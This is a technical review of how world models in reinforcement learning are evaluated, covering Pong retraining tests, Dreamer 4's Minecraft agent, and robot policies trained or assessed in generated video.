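An agent such as DreamerV3 learns to play from its world model's predictions, so a high score in the real game seems to show that the predictions are accurate. Lu, Xia and colleagues tested this in *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* by training five agents on Pong with the two hours of play that Atari 100k allows: DreamerV3, the diffusion agent DIAMOND, the transformer agents TWISTER and STORM, and Simulus, which predicts tokens. They then froze each final world model and tested it without the policy that had trained alongside it.

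### Five frozen models of Pong

To look for errors, the team had an independent PPO policy, trained in the real game, play inside each model. It chose its actions from the frames the model generated, for up to 512 steps, or about 34 seconds of play. All five models made obvious mistakes. The ball vanished in DreamerV3's model, and the agent's paddle vanished in DIAMOND's. In TWISTER's, the ball and paddle interacted in impossible ways. Simulus's ball reversed direction for no reason, and STORM's paddle didn't respond properly to the joystick.

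When the agents' original policies played instead, the same models produced consistent video, so a developer who watched only those rollouts would have missed the errors. The team judged the rollouts by eye and didn't count the mistakes. The rollouts were also much longer than the 15 steps DreamerV3 uses in training.

The team then used the agent's own training procedure to train a new policy from scratch inside each frozen model, and had each policy play 20 real games. The table gives the average Pong returns.

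| World model | Original agent | New policy |
|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | −5.5 | −20.9 |
| DIAMOND | 19.7 | −9.6 |
| TWISTER | 17.7 | −13.3 |
| Simulus | 20.8 | −11.6 |
| STORM | 18.7 | −21.0 |

The new policies from DreamerV3's and STORM's models did no better than random play, which scores −20.7. DreamerV3's drop is the smallest only because its original agent was already losing and no score can go below −21.

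Lu and colleagues repeated this retraining test on all 26 games of Atari 100k, except with DIAMOND, where it would have taken about 17 days per game. The new policy did worse than the original agent in 23 games for DreamerV3, 22 each for TWISTER and Simulus, and all 26 for STORM. Simulus's new policies kept at least 80 per cent of the original score in 10 games, including Freeway (30.8 against 31.6), but in Kangaroo the score fell from 8,220 to 0. STORM's new policies scored exactly 0 in 13 games, including Krull, where random play earns 1,598. Scores that far below random suggest that the policies got stuck on useless actions, or that something went wrong with STORM in particular.

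These results come from one training run per agent and one per new policy. The 20 test games show how much a policy's score varies from game to game, but not how much it might vary between training runs. Some of the reproduced agents were also much weaker than the published ones. For example, DreamerV3 scored 251 in Frostbite, compared with a published 3,377.

A more serious gap is that the team didn't train a policy in the real emulator with the same procedure and number of steps, so part of the drop could come from using the procedure outside the loop it was designed for. Policies can still learn well inside a frozen model, since Kim's recovered most of an expert's skill inside frozen models trained on the expert's recordings. The drops are so large and so common across the designs that errors in the models probably explain much of them.

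### Accurate only near the current policy

Lu and colleagues suggest that the model works as a local source of extra data. Because new real play keeps correcting it, the model only has to be accurate in situations close to those the policy currently reaches, and only until the next correction. A new policy in a frozen model may behave quite differently from the original policy, and no new real play corrects the model errors it encounters.

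A beginner's play shouldn't be entirely new to the final model, which has trained on the whole replay buffer, including the agent's clumsy early games. But a new policy doesn't have to improve along the same path as the original agent. Chen and colleagues' agents reached places that the original agent had rarely visited, even when they learned from a complete record of its training.

Lu and colleagues tested their explanation by stopping updates to the world model at different points while real play and policy training continued. Every run lasted 1.5 times as long as normal training. The table gives the final Pong returns.

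| When the model was frozen | DreamerV3 | DIAMOND | TWISTER | Simulus | STORM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 1.0 | 20.8 | 21.0 | 14.8 | 20.4 |
| At 50% of normal training | −19.0 | 16.2 | 19.2 | 20.5 | −7.2 |
| At 75% | −21.0 | 14.5 | 7.4 | 18.2 | 11.6 |
| At 100% | −21.0 | 11.4 | 8.8 | 18.9 | 20.0 |

The results only partly support the explanation. DreamerV3 collapsed when its world model was frozen, and DIAMOND and TWISTER got worse. But if the explanation were right, freezing the model earlier should have done more harm, and for DIAMOND it did less. Simulus scored higher with a frozen model.

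Simulus and STORM fit the idea that a model is accurate mainly near its own policy. When their models were frozen at the end of normal training, their existing policies still scored 18.9 and 20.0, respectively, after further training. The new policies in the retraining test scored −11.6 and −21.0. A model can apparently be good enough to maintain skilled play but not to train a new policy from scratch.

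Independent evidence comes from MuZero, which predicts rewards, values and policies instead of images. He, Moerland and colleagues (2023), in *What model does MuZero learn?*, trained 80 agents on Breakout and two simpler tasks, balancing a pole on a cart and landing a spacecraft. They compared each model's predicted return for short sequences of actions with the actual return. The error was larger for sequences the agent was less likely to choose. In the two simpler tasks, models from early in training were also very inaccurate at evaluating the better policies the same agent learned later, so searching such a model for longer wouldn't necessarily find those policies.

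He et al. then removed the policy's guidance from MuZero's search and estimated values with random play inside the model. This unguided search worked to some extent on the pole task but failed completely on the other two. MuZero's policy therefore saves time and also keeps the search among actions whose outcomes the model predicts well.

### MoSim and the cheetah

Most researchers judge a world model by its agent's score. In *Neural Motion Simulator*, Hao, Lu and colleagues (2025) measured the accuracy of the model's predictions directly. Their model, MoSim, predicts a robot's joint positions and speeds rather than images, and its structure follows the general form of the equations for rigid bodies. Two of the team also worked on the Pong study, so the two papers aren't independent.

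One study compared MoSim with DreamerV3's world model on several simulated robots. For a running cheetah, the results depended heavily on the training data. When predicting random movements over 16 steps, a DreamerV3 model trained on its agent's own experience had a mean squared error of 6.5, compared with 0.19 for one trained on random movements. On the movements of another trained agent, the model trained on its agent's experience did better, with an error of 4.9 compared with 11.1. Over 100 steps, however, the model trained on random movements had the lower error on both kinds of movement.

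Hao and colleagues also trained new policies entirely inside a frozen MoSim. On three tasks, these policies scored nearly as well as ones trained in the real simulator, so a world model can pass the retraining test, at least without images. On the cheetah task, the policy stalled at about 100 points out of 1,000. To find out why, the team shortened the episodes in the real simulator and found that the learning algorithm needed at least 500 steps per episode. MoSim could predict only 60 steps by their measure. The policy also moved into situations unlike MoSim's training data, and a penalty for unfamiliar states stopped its score from declining later in training.

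MoSim did much better when the team updated it every 100 real steps and had it predict just one step ahead from recorded situations. The agent then beat DreamerV3 on the cheetah task within 500,000 steps. With a version trained on random movements and never updated, the agent improved at first, but then its performance collapsed. This agrees with the explanation for Pong, although the two versions also had different training data.

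### High reward with poor predictions

Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, found a similar gap in three simple control tasks: a pendulum, a pole on a cart and a two-jointed arm. They gave each model the start of a recording and the actions that followed, and let it predict its own latent state H steps ahead. They then compared this prediction, ẑ, with the state z that the encoder computed from the real observations:

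R² = 1 − Σ(z − ẑ)² / Σ(z − z̄)²

where z̄ is the average state. This score, latent rollout consistency, is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average. A model could cheat by encoding almost nothing, so the team also checked whether another network could recover the real positions and speeds from the latent state.

DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 (an agent that plans in a latent model) often earned high rewards from images even though their predictions went wrong within a few steps. They predicted speeds especially poorly. The test used recordings of random actions, so a model that was accurate only near its own policy would also do badly.

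Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider also tested the models on the tasks themselves, by removing TD-MPC2's reward, value and policy networks and planning with its frozen dynamics alone. Where the predictions were consistent, this worked as well as the full agent. In the image versions of the pendulum and pole tasks, consistency was close to zero and the reward fell sharply, so the other networks had evidently been making up for the poor dynamics. For a version of TD-MPC2 trained on 30 tasks without images, the correlation between reward and consistency across the tasks was −0.11, which is indistinguishable from zero.

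A theorem seems to point the other way. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove that an agent must have learned an accurate model if it is competent at a wide enough range of goals with several stages. Let P be the true probability that an action leads from one state to another, and P̂ an estimate worked out from the agent's choices. If the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance for all goals with up to n stages, then

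|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

In the proof, the agent chooses between two incompatible goals. For example, it might have to bet on whether an action will work more or less than 20 times in 50 attempts. A competent agent picks the more likely outcome, so enough of these choices can be used to estimate the probability that the action works. For P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the estimate is within 0.11 of the true value when n is 51, and within 0.034 when n is 501.

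The theorem doesn't contradict the experiments, because it applies to agents that are competent at many goals and a Pong agent has only one. Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent concerned only with the immediate result of its next action needn't have learned a world model. Their main result covers environments that the agent can observe fully, and it concerns knowledge contained in the policy's choices. It doesn't imply that a separate network called the world model must be accurate.

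### Extra weight for the ball

Since many of the errors in Pong involved the ball, Lu and colleagues added a term to the world model's training loss:

L = Σₚ mₚ (xₚ − x̂ₚ)² / max(1, Σₚ mₚ)

Here xₚ is a pixel value in the real image, x̂ₚ is the prediction, and mₚ is 1 on the ball and 0 elsewhere. The division makes the loss independent of the ball's size, and the "max" avoids dividing by zero when there is no ball. If the ball covers one pixel out of 4,096 and the model leaves it out, a squared error of 0.25 at that pixel adds only 0.00006 to the average image loss. The new term is 0.25, so even with a weight of 0.1 it contributes 0.025, about 400 times as much. An image-segmentation program marked the ball in the recordings, guided by a few frames that people had labelled.

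The team trained each design with and without the new term on the same 100,000 steps recorded by the DIAMOND agent. They then trained identical policies on the images each frozen model generated. The table gives the policies' average returns in real Pong over three versions of each model.

| World model | Without the ball term | With it | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | −19.2 | −13.4 | 5.8 |
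| DIAMOND | −9.6 | −1.0 | 8.6 |
| TWISTER | −20.3 | −8.3 | 12.0 |
| Simulus | −16.8 | −5.1 | 11.7 |
| STORM | −21.0 | −21.0 | 0.0 |

STORM's main problem was how it responded to actions, which a sharper image of the ball doesn't fix. Even the best of the other policies lost on average.

The gains are probably overstated, because the team tried three weights for the new term and chose the best one for each design using the same scores it reports. A poor choice could do harm, as with DIAMOND, which scored −1.0 with a weight of 0.01 but −20.8 with a weight of 1. The team also repeated the experiment on recordings from the STORM agent, which gives a fairer test of the chosen weights. In that test, DIAMOND gained 2.3 points and Simulus gained 1.8, while TWISTER stayed at −21.0 and DreamerV3 lost 1.6. Changing the recordings made a larger difference for Simulus, which scored −16.8 with DIAMOND's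 recordings and 1.0 with STORM's, without any ball term.

### Testing a model apart from its agent

An agent's score shows that its model, policy, value estimates and supply of real data work well enough together on one task. The underlying problem, named in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020), is that researchers train the model to predict well but use it to earn reward. Eysenbach, Khazatsky and colleagues point out in *Mismatched No More* (2021) that an agent may seek out the few mistakes of an accurate model, or behave in ways that never expose the errors of a bad one. Hidden errors may not matter for a single fixed task, but they matter much more if the environment changes, as the thesis *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025) notes, or if someone reuses the model for a new policy.

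*How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues that the right test of a world model depends on what the model is for. It distinguishes open-loop tests, in which the model predicts from a real history, from closed-loop tests, in which a policy acts on the model's own output. Many models do well on open-loop tests and much worse on closed-loop ones. Yet the survey *Do World Models Make Better Robots?* (2026) found 34 benchmarks that score world models directly, and all of them are open-loop. In the closed-loop tests of *World-in-World* (2025), success depended more on how well a model followed the agent's actions than on visual quality.

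A researcher can test a model meant for planning by starting from the same situation several times, trying different actions, and comparing each prediction with what really happens. *PrimeSim* (2026) describes WorldSimProbe, a set of tests for robot simulators that takes a similar approach. The tests make small and large changes to the robot's actions and check whether the predicted motion changes by the right amount. They also include movements in which the robot touches nothing, to catch models that predict objects will move anyway.

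A model meant for comparing policies should rank them correctly, even if its predicted scores are wrong. The survey *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) warns that the accuracy of the ranking depends on which policies are tested, because a model's predictions may be wrong for a policy that visits new situations.

A model that ranks policies well is not necessarily safe to train in. In *World Models Need Not Be Right to Rank Policies Right*, Ariq and Ahmad (2026) used frozen models to rank 45 policies for each of two simulated robots, working from joint readings rather than images. The models ordered about 98 per cent of the policy pairs correctly for one robot and 90 per cent for the other. Ariq and Ahmad then trained ten policies per robot a little further inside the models, and the policies' real returns fell on average. One policy's real return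 dropped from 329 to 150, while its predicted return rose from 372 to 373.

A model meant for training policies therefore needs a retraining test like the one in Pong. *WorldArena 2.0* (2026) has made this a standard benchmark for robot models. It fixes the world model and the reward model, trains a policy with them, and scores it in the true simulator. A low score could still come from the reward model or the learning algorithm rather than the world model. Running the same algorithm in the true simulator, as Hao and colleagues did with the cheetah, helps separate these causes.

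## Can agents learn from recordings and robot video, with little or no live practice?

An agent that learns only from recordings gets no new real experience to correct its model where the policy exploits the model's errors. The policy can train on the same faulty prediction thousands of times in imagined practice, and the developer may not discover the fault until the finished agent fails.

A model trained on recordings of skilled people is especially likely to predict success for actions that would fail. Suppose that in every recording where a robot's gripper closes near a cup, the cup then rises. The model can predict all of these recordings correctly by learning that cups rise when grippers close. It will then predict a rising cup even when the gripper misses by a centimetre, and a policy trained in the model will be rewarded for missing.

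Developers still have good reasons to avoid live practice. Danijar Hafner, who led the work on Dreamer, told the podcast TalkRL that a partly trained humanoid robot would fall and break itself. Someone would also have to set up many different scenes and reset them after every attempt.

### A world model of Minecraft from 2,541 hours of play

Dreamer 4, from September 2025, learned Minecraft entirely from recordings. Hafner and colleagues used 2,541 hours of gameplay that OpenAI had paid contractors to record for its VPT project. The recordings contain video, mouse and keyboard actions, and a log of events such as crafting a tool. The researchers first trained the world model, then added a policy and a reward head, and finally improved the policy in imagination.

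The world model has two networks. The first, the tokenizer, compresses each frame from 691,200 colour values to 8,192 numbers. It learns by reconstructing frames with up to 90 per cent of their image patches hidden, so it has to infer the missing parts from the rest. The second is a transformer that predicts the next compressed frame from earlier compressed frames and actions. It has 1.6 billion parameters and can use the last 192 frames, or 9.6 seconds of play.

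The transformer generates each code by removing noise, as DIAMOND does with whole frames. In training, the program mixes a clean code x₁ with random noise x₀:

x_τ = (1 − τ) x₀ + τ x₁

Here τ runs from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (clean). To generate a new code, the program starts from noise and moves towards a clean code. The first guess is blurred, so an ordinary model of this kind takes many small steps, often 64, and revises its direction at each one. That makes it far too slow for imagination training.

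Dreamer 4 needs only four steps because it uses a method called shortcut forcing. The network receives the step size as an extra input and learns to make one large step end where two smaller ones would. Suppose a number in the code is 0, and two steps of size ¼ would move it at speeds of 2 and then 6, taking it to 0.5 and then 2. To reach 2 in one step of size ½, the network must predict a speed of 4, the average of the two. The network learns the smallest steps from real recordings, and each larger size from the size below it. The "forcing" in the name comes from diffusion forcing, which gives each frame in a training sequence its own amount of noise.

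Hafner and colleagues added these changes one at a time and measured video quality with the Fréchet video distance, which compares the statistics of generated and real videos (lower is better).

| Version of the model | Frames per second | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary diffusion forcing, 64 steps | 0.8 | 306 |
| The same with 4 steps | 9.1 | 875 |
| With shortcut training | 9.1 | 329 |
| Predicting the clean code, with the loss measured on it | 9.1 | 151 |
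| Giving less noisy examples more weight | 9.1 | 102 |
| Final model | 21.4 | 57 |

Shortcut training recovered nearly all of the quality lost by taking fewer steps. The next large gain came from measuring the loss on the clean code instead of on the direction towards it. Predicting the clean code without changing the loss had barely lowered the distance (from 329 to 326). The team suspects that clean codes are more structured targets, which reduces the tiny errors that build up over a long video. The final model also has a faster architecture and a more detailed code for each frame. On one H100 processor, it runs slightly faster than the game's 20 frames per second. According to Hafner, this is still about 40 times slower than Dreamer 3's model, which remains the better choice for simple tasks.

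A person tested Dreamer 4's model without an agent by attempting 16 tasks inside it, such as building a wall or riding a boat. The person completed 14, compared with 5 in Oasis, the best of the earlier Minecraft models tested. Oasis tended to fill in large structures that the player had never built after the player placed a few blocks. Dreamer 4's model retains only the last 9.6 seconds, however, and items in the inventory sometimes change for no reason.

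### Cloning a player, then improving it

In the second phase, the team added tokens to the transformer that specify which of 20 tasks to do, such as mining a log or crafting a furnace. Small networks use these tokens to predict the player's next actions and whether the task earns its reward. This gives the agent a cloned policy, which imitates the recorded players.

The extra tokens can use information from the video, but the video predictions can't use information from the tokens. Otherwise, the model could learn that sequences labelled "mine a diamond" tend to end with a diamond, and predict a diamond regardless of what the agent did. The policy learns to imitate only sequences that complete a task, but the world model learns from a random sample of all the recordings, because a world model trained mostly on successes would predict success too often.

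The third phase is imagination training. The transformer stays frozen, and only the policy and a new value head change. Each rollout starts from a recorded situation, and the program computes lambda-returns from the predicted rewards and values, as in earlier Dreamers. It then sorts the imagined actions into those that did better than the value head expected and those that did worse, and minimises

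L = ½ · mean₋[ln π(a | s)] − ½ · mean₊[ln π(a | s)] + 0.3 · mean[KL(π ‖ π₀)]

where π is the current policy, π₀ is a frozen copy of the cloned one, and mean₊ and mean₋ are averages over the better and worse actions. The first two terms make good actions more likely and bad ones less likely. They ignore how much better or worse an action was, so a hugely overestimated return has no more influence than a slightly overestimated one.

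The last term penalises departures from the cloned policy. If there are two possible actions, raising the probability of one from 40 to 60 per cent adds about 0.02 to the loss, but raising it from 1 to 50 per cent adds 0.48. The agent can therefore easily learn to favour one common human action over another, but it needs strong evidence to take an action that people almost never take.

### Seven diamonds in a thousand games

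Hafner and colleagues tested each agent in 1,000 one-hour games, each starting in a new world with an empty inventory. The table gives the percentage of games in which the agent obtained each item. The three agents in the middle only imitate players. One starts from random weights, one from Google's vision-language model Gemma 3, and one from Dreamer 4's world model.

| Item | VPT | Cloning from scratch | Cloning from Gemma 3 | Cloning from the world model | Dreamer 4 |
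|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 84.3 | 97.3 | 98.5 | 99.6 | 99.1 |
| Planks | 65.3 | 95.7 | 98.3 | 99.6 | 98.9 |
| Crafting table | 4.7 | 93.5 | 97.2 | 99.1 | 98.5 |
| Stick | 52.6 | 95.0 | 97.7 | 98.9 | 98.7 |
| Wooden pickaxe | 0.0 | 86.5 | 94.1 | 97.3 | 96.6 |
| Cobblestone | 6.9 | 83.9 | 91.6 | 97.2 | 95.9 |
| Stone pickaxe | 0.0 | 53.8 | 76.7 | 89.4 | 90.1 |
| Iron ore | 0.1 | 26.5 | 46.3 | 62.9 | 66.7 |
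| Furnace | 0.0 | 16.2 | 42.4 | 51.1 | 58.1 |
| Iron ingot | 0.1 | 4.3 | 22.5 | 27.8 | 39.5 |
| Iron pickaxe | 0.0 | 0.6 | 11.2 | 16.9 | 29.0 |
| At least one diamond | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.7 |

Dreamer 4's developers describe it as the first agent to obtain diamonds in Minecraft after learning only from recordings. It succeeded in 0.7 per cent of games.

The last two columns show that imagination training raised the rate for iron pickaxes from 16.9 to 29.0 per cent, but made no real difference to the early items, which the cloned policy nearly always obtained. It also cut the average time to make an iron pickaxe from 17.0 to 13.3 minutes. The extra pickaxes probably explain part of the gain in diamonds. Dreamer 4 found about one diamond for every 41 games in which it made an iron pickaxe. At that rate, the cloned policy would have found about four diamonds in the 169 games in which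 it made an iron pickaxe. It found none, perhaps through bad luck, though having less time left to search may also have mattered.

The comparison with VPT is harder to interpret. The VPT agent in the table learned from 270,000 hours of web video, with actions that another network had estimated, so Dreamer 4 used about a hundredth of the data. But Dreamer 4 also received instructions that VPT did not. During each game, a fixed list of 25 steps specified what it should do next, such as "mine 3 iron ore", and how many times.

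Other results from the paper allow a fairer comparison with VPT. Without instructions, cloning from scratch on the contractors' recordings produced a stone pickaxe in 8.8 per cent of games, compared with zero for VPT. Starting from the world model raised this to 38.4 per cent, adding the instructions raised it to 89.4, and imagination training raised it to 90.1. Most of the improvement over VPT on stone pickaxes therefore came from accurate action labels, the features learned by predicting video, and the instructions. For iron pickaxes, cloning from the world model succeeded in only 0.1 per cent of games without instructions, against 16.9 per cent with them, when the agent had learned to carry out a long plan written by people.

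### Rebuilding the simulator in the open

An independent team has reproduced part of this work. Diego Martì Monso, Francesco Sacco and Edward Hu, with support from the company Reactor, released the code for OpenDreamer on July 20, 2026. According to *OpenDreamer* (2026), a summary by the software company Noqta, the release included the tokenizer and a 1.6-billion-parameter world model that runs in real time on one processor. It did not yet include the cloned policy or the imagination training, so it didn't test the diamond result.

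The team also documented what went wrong. One optimiser, the algorithm that adjusts the network's weights, caused sudden jumps in the training loss, and comparing it with a more stable one took about 400 hours on Nvidia's B200 processors. Using low-precision numbers in the wrong parts of the network destabilised training. The final weights produced poor video, so the team had to use a running average of the weights instead. Decoding the recorded videos was too slow to keep the processors busy, so the team compressed all the recordings in advance. Noqta reports that the network predicts clean codes, as Dreamer 4's does, but the team measured the loss on the direction of travel. In Hafner's tests, measuring it on the clean code had cut the video distance by more than half.

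### From game recordings to robots

Far fewer recordings with known actions exist for robots than for Minecraft, but ordinary video is plentiful. Hafner and colleagues therefore tested how many action labels a world model needs. They trained on all 2,541 hours of their Minecraft video but hid most of the actions. On one measure of prediction accuracy (the peak signal-to-noise ratio), 100 hours of actions gave 85 per cent of the benefit of having them all, and 10 hours gave 53 per cent. In another test, the model saw video from all three of Minecraft's worlds but actions only from the normal one. It still got 76 per cent of the benefit in the other two. Those worlds have the same physics and controls as the normal one, so learning a robot's movements from videos of people would be harder.

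The team also trained the model on 180 hours of robot recordings, which included failures. People could then steer a robot arm within the model's predictions to pick up objects or turn over a bowl. This tested the predictions, not a robot policy.

An earlier version of Dreamer had already trained physical robots. In DayDreamer, a 2023 project by Philipp Wu and co-workers, a four-legged robot learned to stand up and walk in about an hour of real practice. The robot collected new data throughout, which soon corrected the model's mistakes.

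Recent work usually starts from a vision-language-action model, or VLA, a large network that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot movements. Developers train VLAs mostly by imitating demonstrations. A small mistake can lead to a situation that no demonstration covers, and the VLA may never have learned how to recover. Practice could fix this, but practising on real robots is slow and expensive, so several groups have let VLAs practise in generated video.

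### Practising in generated video

*WMPO* (Zhu, Yan and colleagues, 2025) starts with a video model trained on a large public collection of robot recordings. Those recordings mostly show successes, so it trains the model further on real attempts by the policy that will practise in it. Without this step, the model's predictions of failures are unreliable. The policy then makes complete attempts in generated video, each of which can last hundreds of frames.

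Video has no score, so the reward comes from another network. It is a classifier trained on real recordings to recognise the final moments of a successful attempt, and it gives each imagined attempt a 1 or a 0. The policy learns with GRPO, a method that compares several attempts from the same starting point:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

If two of eight attempts succeed, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each success gets an advantage of 1.73 and each failure gets −0.58. If the classifier mistakes one of the failures for a success, all three "successes" get 1.29, so the misclassified failure is reinforced as strongly as the real successes. WMPO has no penalty for moving away from the cloned policy, which saves memory and encourages new behaviour. Its protection against such mistakes depends on the accuracy of the classifier and the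 video model.

Zhu and colleagues report that WMPO beat methods that trained directly on real attempts, in both simulated and real-robot tests. When fitting a square onto a peg, the policy learned to correct itself after a poor approach, although the demonstrations included no such corrections.

Liu, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *World-VLA-Loop*, found that existing video models often show a successful grasp when the recorded movements should make the gripper miss. Their training data therefore include near misses, with about 50 successes and 50 failures for each new task. The video model's reward head predicts success from the same internal code that produces the picture. Training the reward head and the video generation together is meant to sharpen the difference between a success and a near miss in the video too.

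After a round of practice, the policy makes different mistakes. A policy that used to close the gripper too early may now close it slightly too far to the left, and the model may have few examples of that mistake. Liu and colleagues therefore run the improved policy on the real robot, add its successes and near misses to the data, update the video model and let the policy practise again. This provides some of the correction that an agent gets from live play, but in occasional batches.

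On two real tasks, placing a cup and pushing a cube, the first round of practice raised the success rate by 23.4 percentage points on one and 13.3 on the other. After the second round, the total gains were 36.7 and 26.6 points. The second round combined a better model with more practice, so the new recordings alone can't be credited with its gain. The figures are consistent with 30 attempts per task, which would make a 13.3-point gain just four more successes. On simulated tasks, the average gain was 12.7 points.

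The reward head's output matched the true outcome in 94 per cent of the 50 cup attempts but only 78 per cent of the 50 cube attempts.

*World-Gymnast* (2026) describes policies trained by reinforcement learning in a world model and tested both there and on real WidowX arms. In the world model, a general vision-language model judges whether the robot has completed the instruction, which avoids training a new judge for each task. The vision-language model gives five verdicts on each attempt, and the majority decides. If each verdict were right 80 per cent of the time and the errors were independent, the majority would be right 94 per cent of the time. But five verdicts from the same network on the same video probably share many errors, which voting doesn't correct.

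Video models can also replace the robot for collecting demonstrations, without any reinforcement learning. Wang, Syed and colleagues (2026), in *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation*, recorded about 600 short episodes of undirected play for each of six real tasks, which took one person around six hours per task. People then used a hand-held controller to demonstrate tasks in the resulting video model, without a robot. The team compared policies trained on 100 of these demonstrations with policies trained on 100 real ones.

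| Type of policy | Score with real demonstrations (%) | Score with demonstrations in the model (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusion Policy | 90.3 | 87.9 |
| ACT | 73.6 | 76.2 |
| π0.5 | 88.8 | 73.1 |

The first two did about equally well with either kind of data, though each score comes from only ten real attempts per task. The third, a large VLA, did better with real demonstrations. Model exploitation is less of a danger here because a person chooses the actions and no optimiser searches for the model's mistakes. The person can still mistake a grasp that would have failed in reality for a successful one.

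### Does success in the video predict success on the robot?

Developers also want to use video models to test policies, because real tests are slow and hard to repeat exactly. Quevedo, Liang and Yang (2025) argue in *Evaluating Robot Policies in a World Model* that one model could serve for all tasks because every robot is subject to the same physics. In a comparison with a conventional simulator, their system, later called WorldGym, ranked policies correctly. But it underestimated the success of familiar actions and overestimated that of unfamiliar ones. These errors are tolerable in a rough comparison but dangerous in training, because a policy can learn to exploit the overestimates.

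*GigaWorld-1* (2026) judges an evaluator mainly by how closely success rates in the model correlate with those in reality. Some recent models do very well on that measure. Wang and colleagues found correlations between 0.85 and 0.99 on four tasks, with 20 starting positions per task. *ProWorld* (2026) reports 0.95 over 12 combinations of policy and task, compared with 0.67 and 0.33 for two other models.

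However, predicted success rates can correlate closely with real ones and still be far off. If three policies succeed 20, 30 and 40 per cent of the time in reality and 60, 70 and 80 per cent in the model, the correlation is 1. Adding recordings of failures to *ProWorld* raised the correlation only from 0.93 to 0.95. But for a policy that really succeeds 10 per cent of the time, the lines fitted to the results give a predicted rate of 26 per cent without those recordings and 19 per cent with them.

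Other studies also tend to find that learned models overestimate how often policies succeed. In Wang and colleagues' tests, policies did slightly better in the model than in reality on three of four tasks. *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) compared two models on three tasks, and both made the tasks easier than they were, though with only five real attempts per policy and task. For *DreamTrue* (2026), people judged generated videos of 240 attempts whose true outcomes were known from a simulator. The baseline models often showed failed grasps as successful. DreamTrue's model cut the average error in success rates from 12.9 to 7.1 percentage points and had almost no overall bias.

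The automatic judge that scores attempts can further inflate a policy's apparent success rate. *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (2026) checked one such judge on 48 real attempts, half of them successes and half failures. The judge counted six of the failures as successes and made no other errors. If that rate held generally, a policy that always failed would appear to succeed a quarter of the time, even in a perfect video model.

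A model can predict a policy's success rate accurately and still be wrong about why the policy fails. *WorldFailBench* (2026) compares failures in the model with real ones by kind, by the stage at which they happen, and by the conditions under which the policy starts to fail. In one example, the real robot fails when it puts the object down, but in the model it fails while carrying it. A developer who relied on that model would try to fix the carrying instead of the placing.

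Measures of picture quality are a poor substitute for these tests. If a generated video shows a cup staying on the table when it should rise, the video gets the outcome wrong even though only a small part of the image is incorrect. In Liu and colleagues' results, generated videos of real tasks had a lower pixel error than those of simulated tasks but showed the correct outcome slightly less often (87 per cent against 89). Visual measures can also rank models differently. When Wang and colleagues compared five video models, a community version of Dreamer 4 came second on one standard measure of image accuracy and last on another.

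A very low pixel error can still be reassuring, since Quevedo and colleagues found that people judged every video below a certain error to be faithful. They recommend measuring the error separately for the robot arm and the objects, because their model reproduced the arm's movements well but had trouble predicting what happened when the arm touched something.

### What the successful cases have in common

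All of these agents started from a policy that could already do part of the task, which reinforcement learning needs when only success is rewarded. With groups of eight attempts, a policy that succeeds 30 per cent of the time gets a mix of successes and failures in 94 per cent of groups, but one that succeeds 1 per cent of the time gets a mix in only 8 per cent and learns nothing from the rest. Dreamer 4 shows the same pattern on a larger scale. Practice helped most with items the cloned policy already obtained fairly often, such as iron ingots and pickaxes, and produced few diamonds.

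The training data were also broader than a set of good demonstrations. Dreamer 4's recordings include many hours of play unrelated to diamonds, Wang and colleagues used undirected play, and the two methods that improved VLAs on real robots both needed recordings of the policy's own failures. Those two methods therefore still need a little live practice.

Dreamer 4 and WMPO handle long rollouts differently. Dreamer 4 estimates the value of what comes after the rollout and stays close to human behaviour. WMPO generates whole attempts, because its developers found that short clips make success hard to judge and easy to fake. It relies on data from the current policy and on training with slightly noisy frames, so that the model can tolerate its own errors. A robot can pick up a cup in a few dozen to a few hundred frames, but a Minecraft game lasts up to 72,000 frames.

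The reward head needs its own test on real attempts, with false successes and false failures counted separately. An overall accuracy of 78 per cent could mean that it labels many real successes as failures, which slows learning, or that it labels many failures as successes, which rewards the policy for failing.

Even Dreamer 4 would probably have benefited from some live practice. Hafner told TalkRL that in experiments left out of the paper, the team let the trained agent play the real game, added the recordings to the data, and updated the model and then the policy. A few such rounds improved the results.
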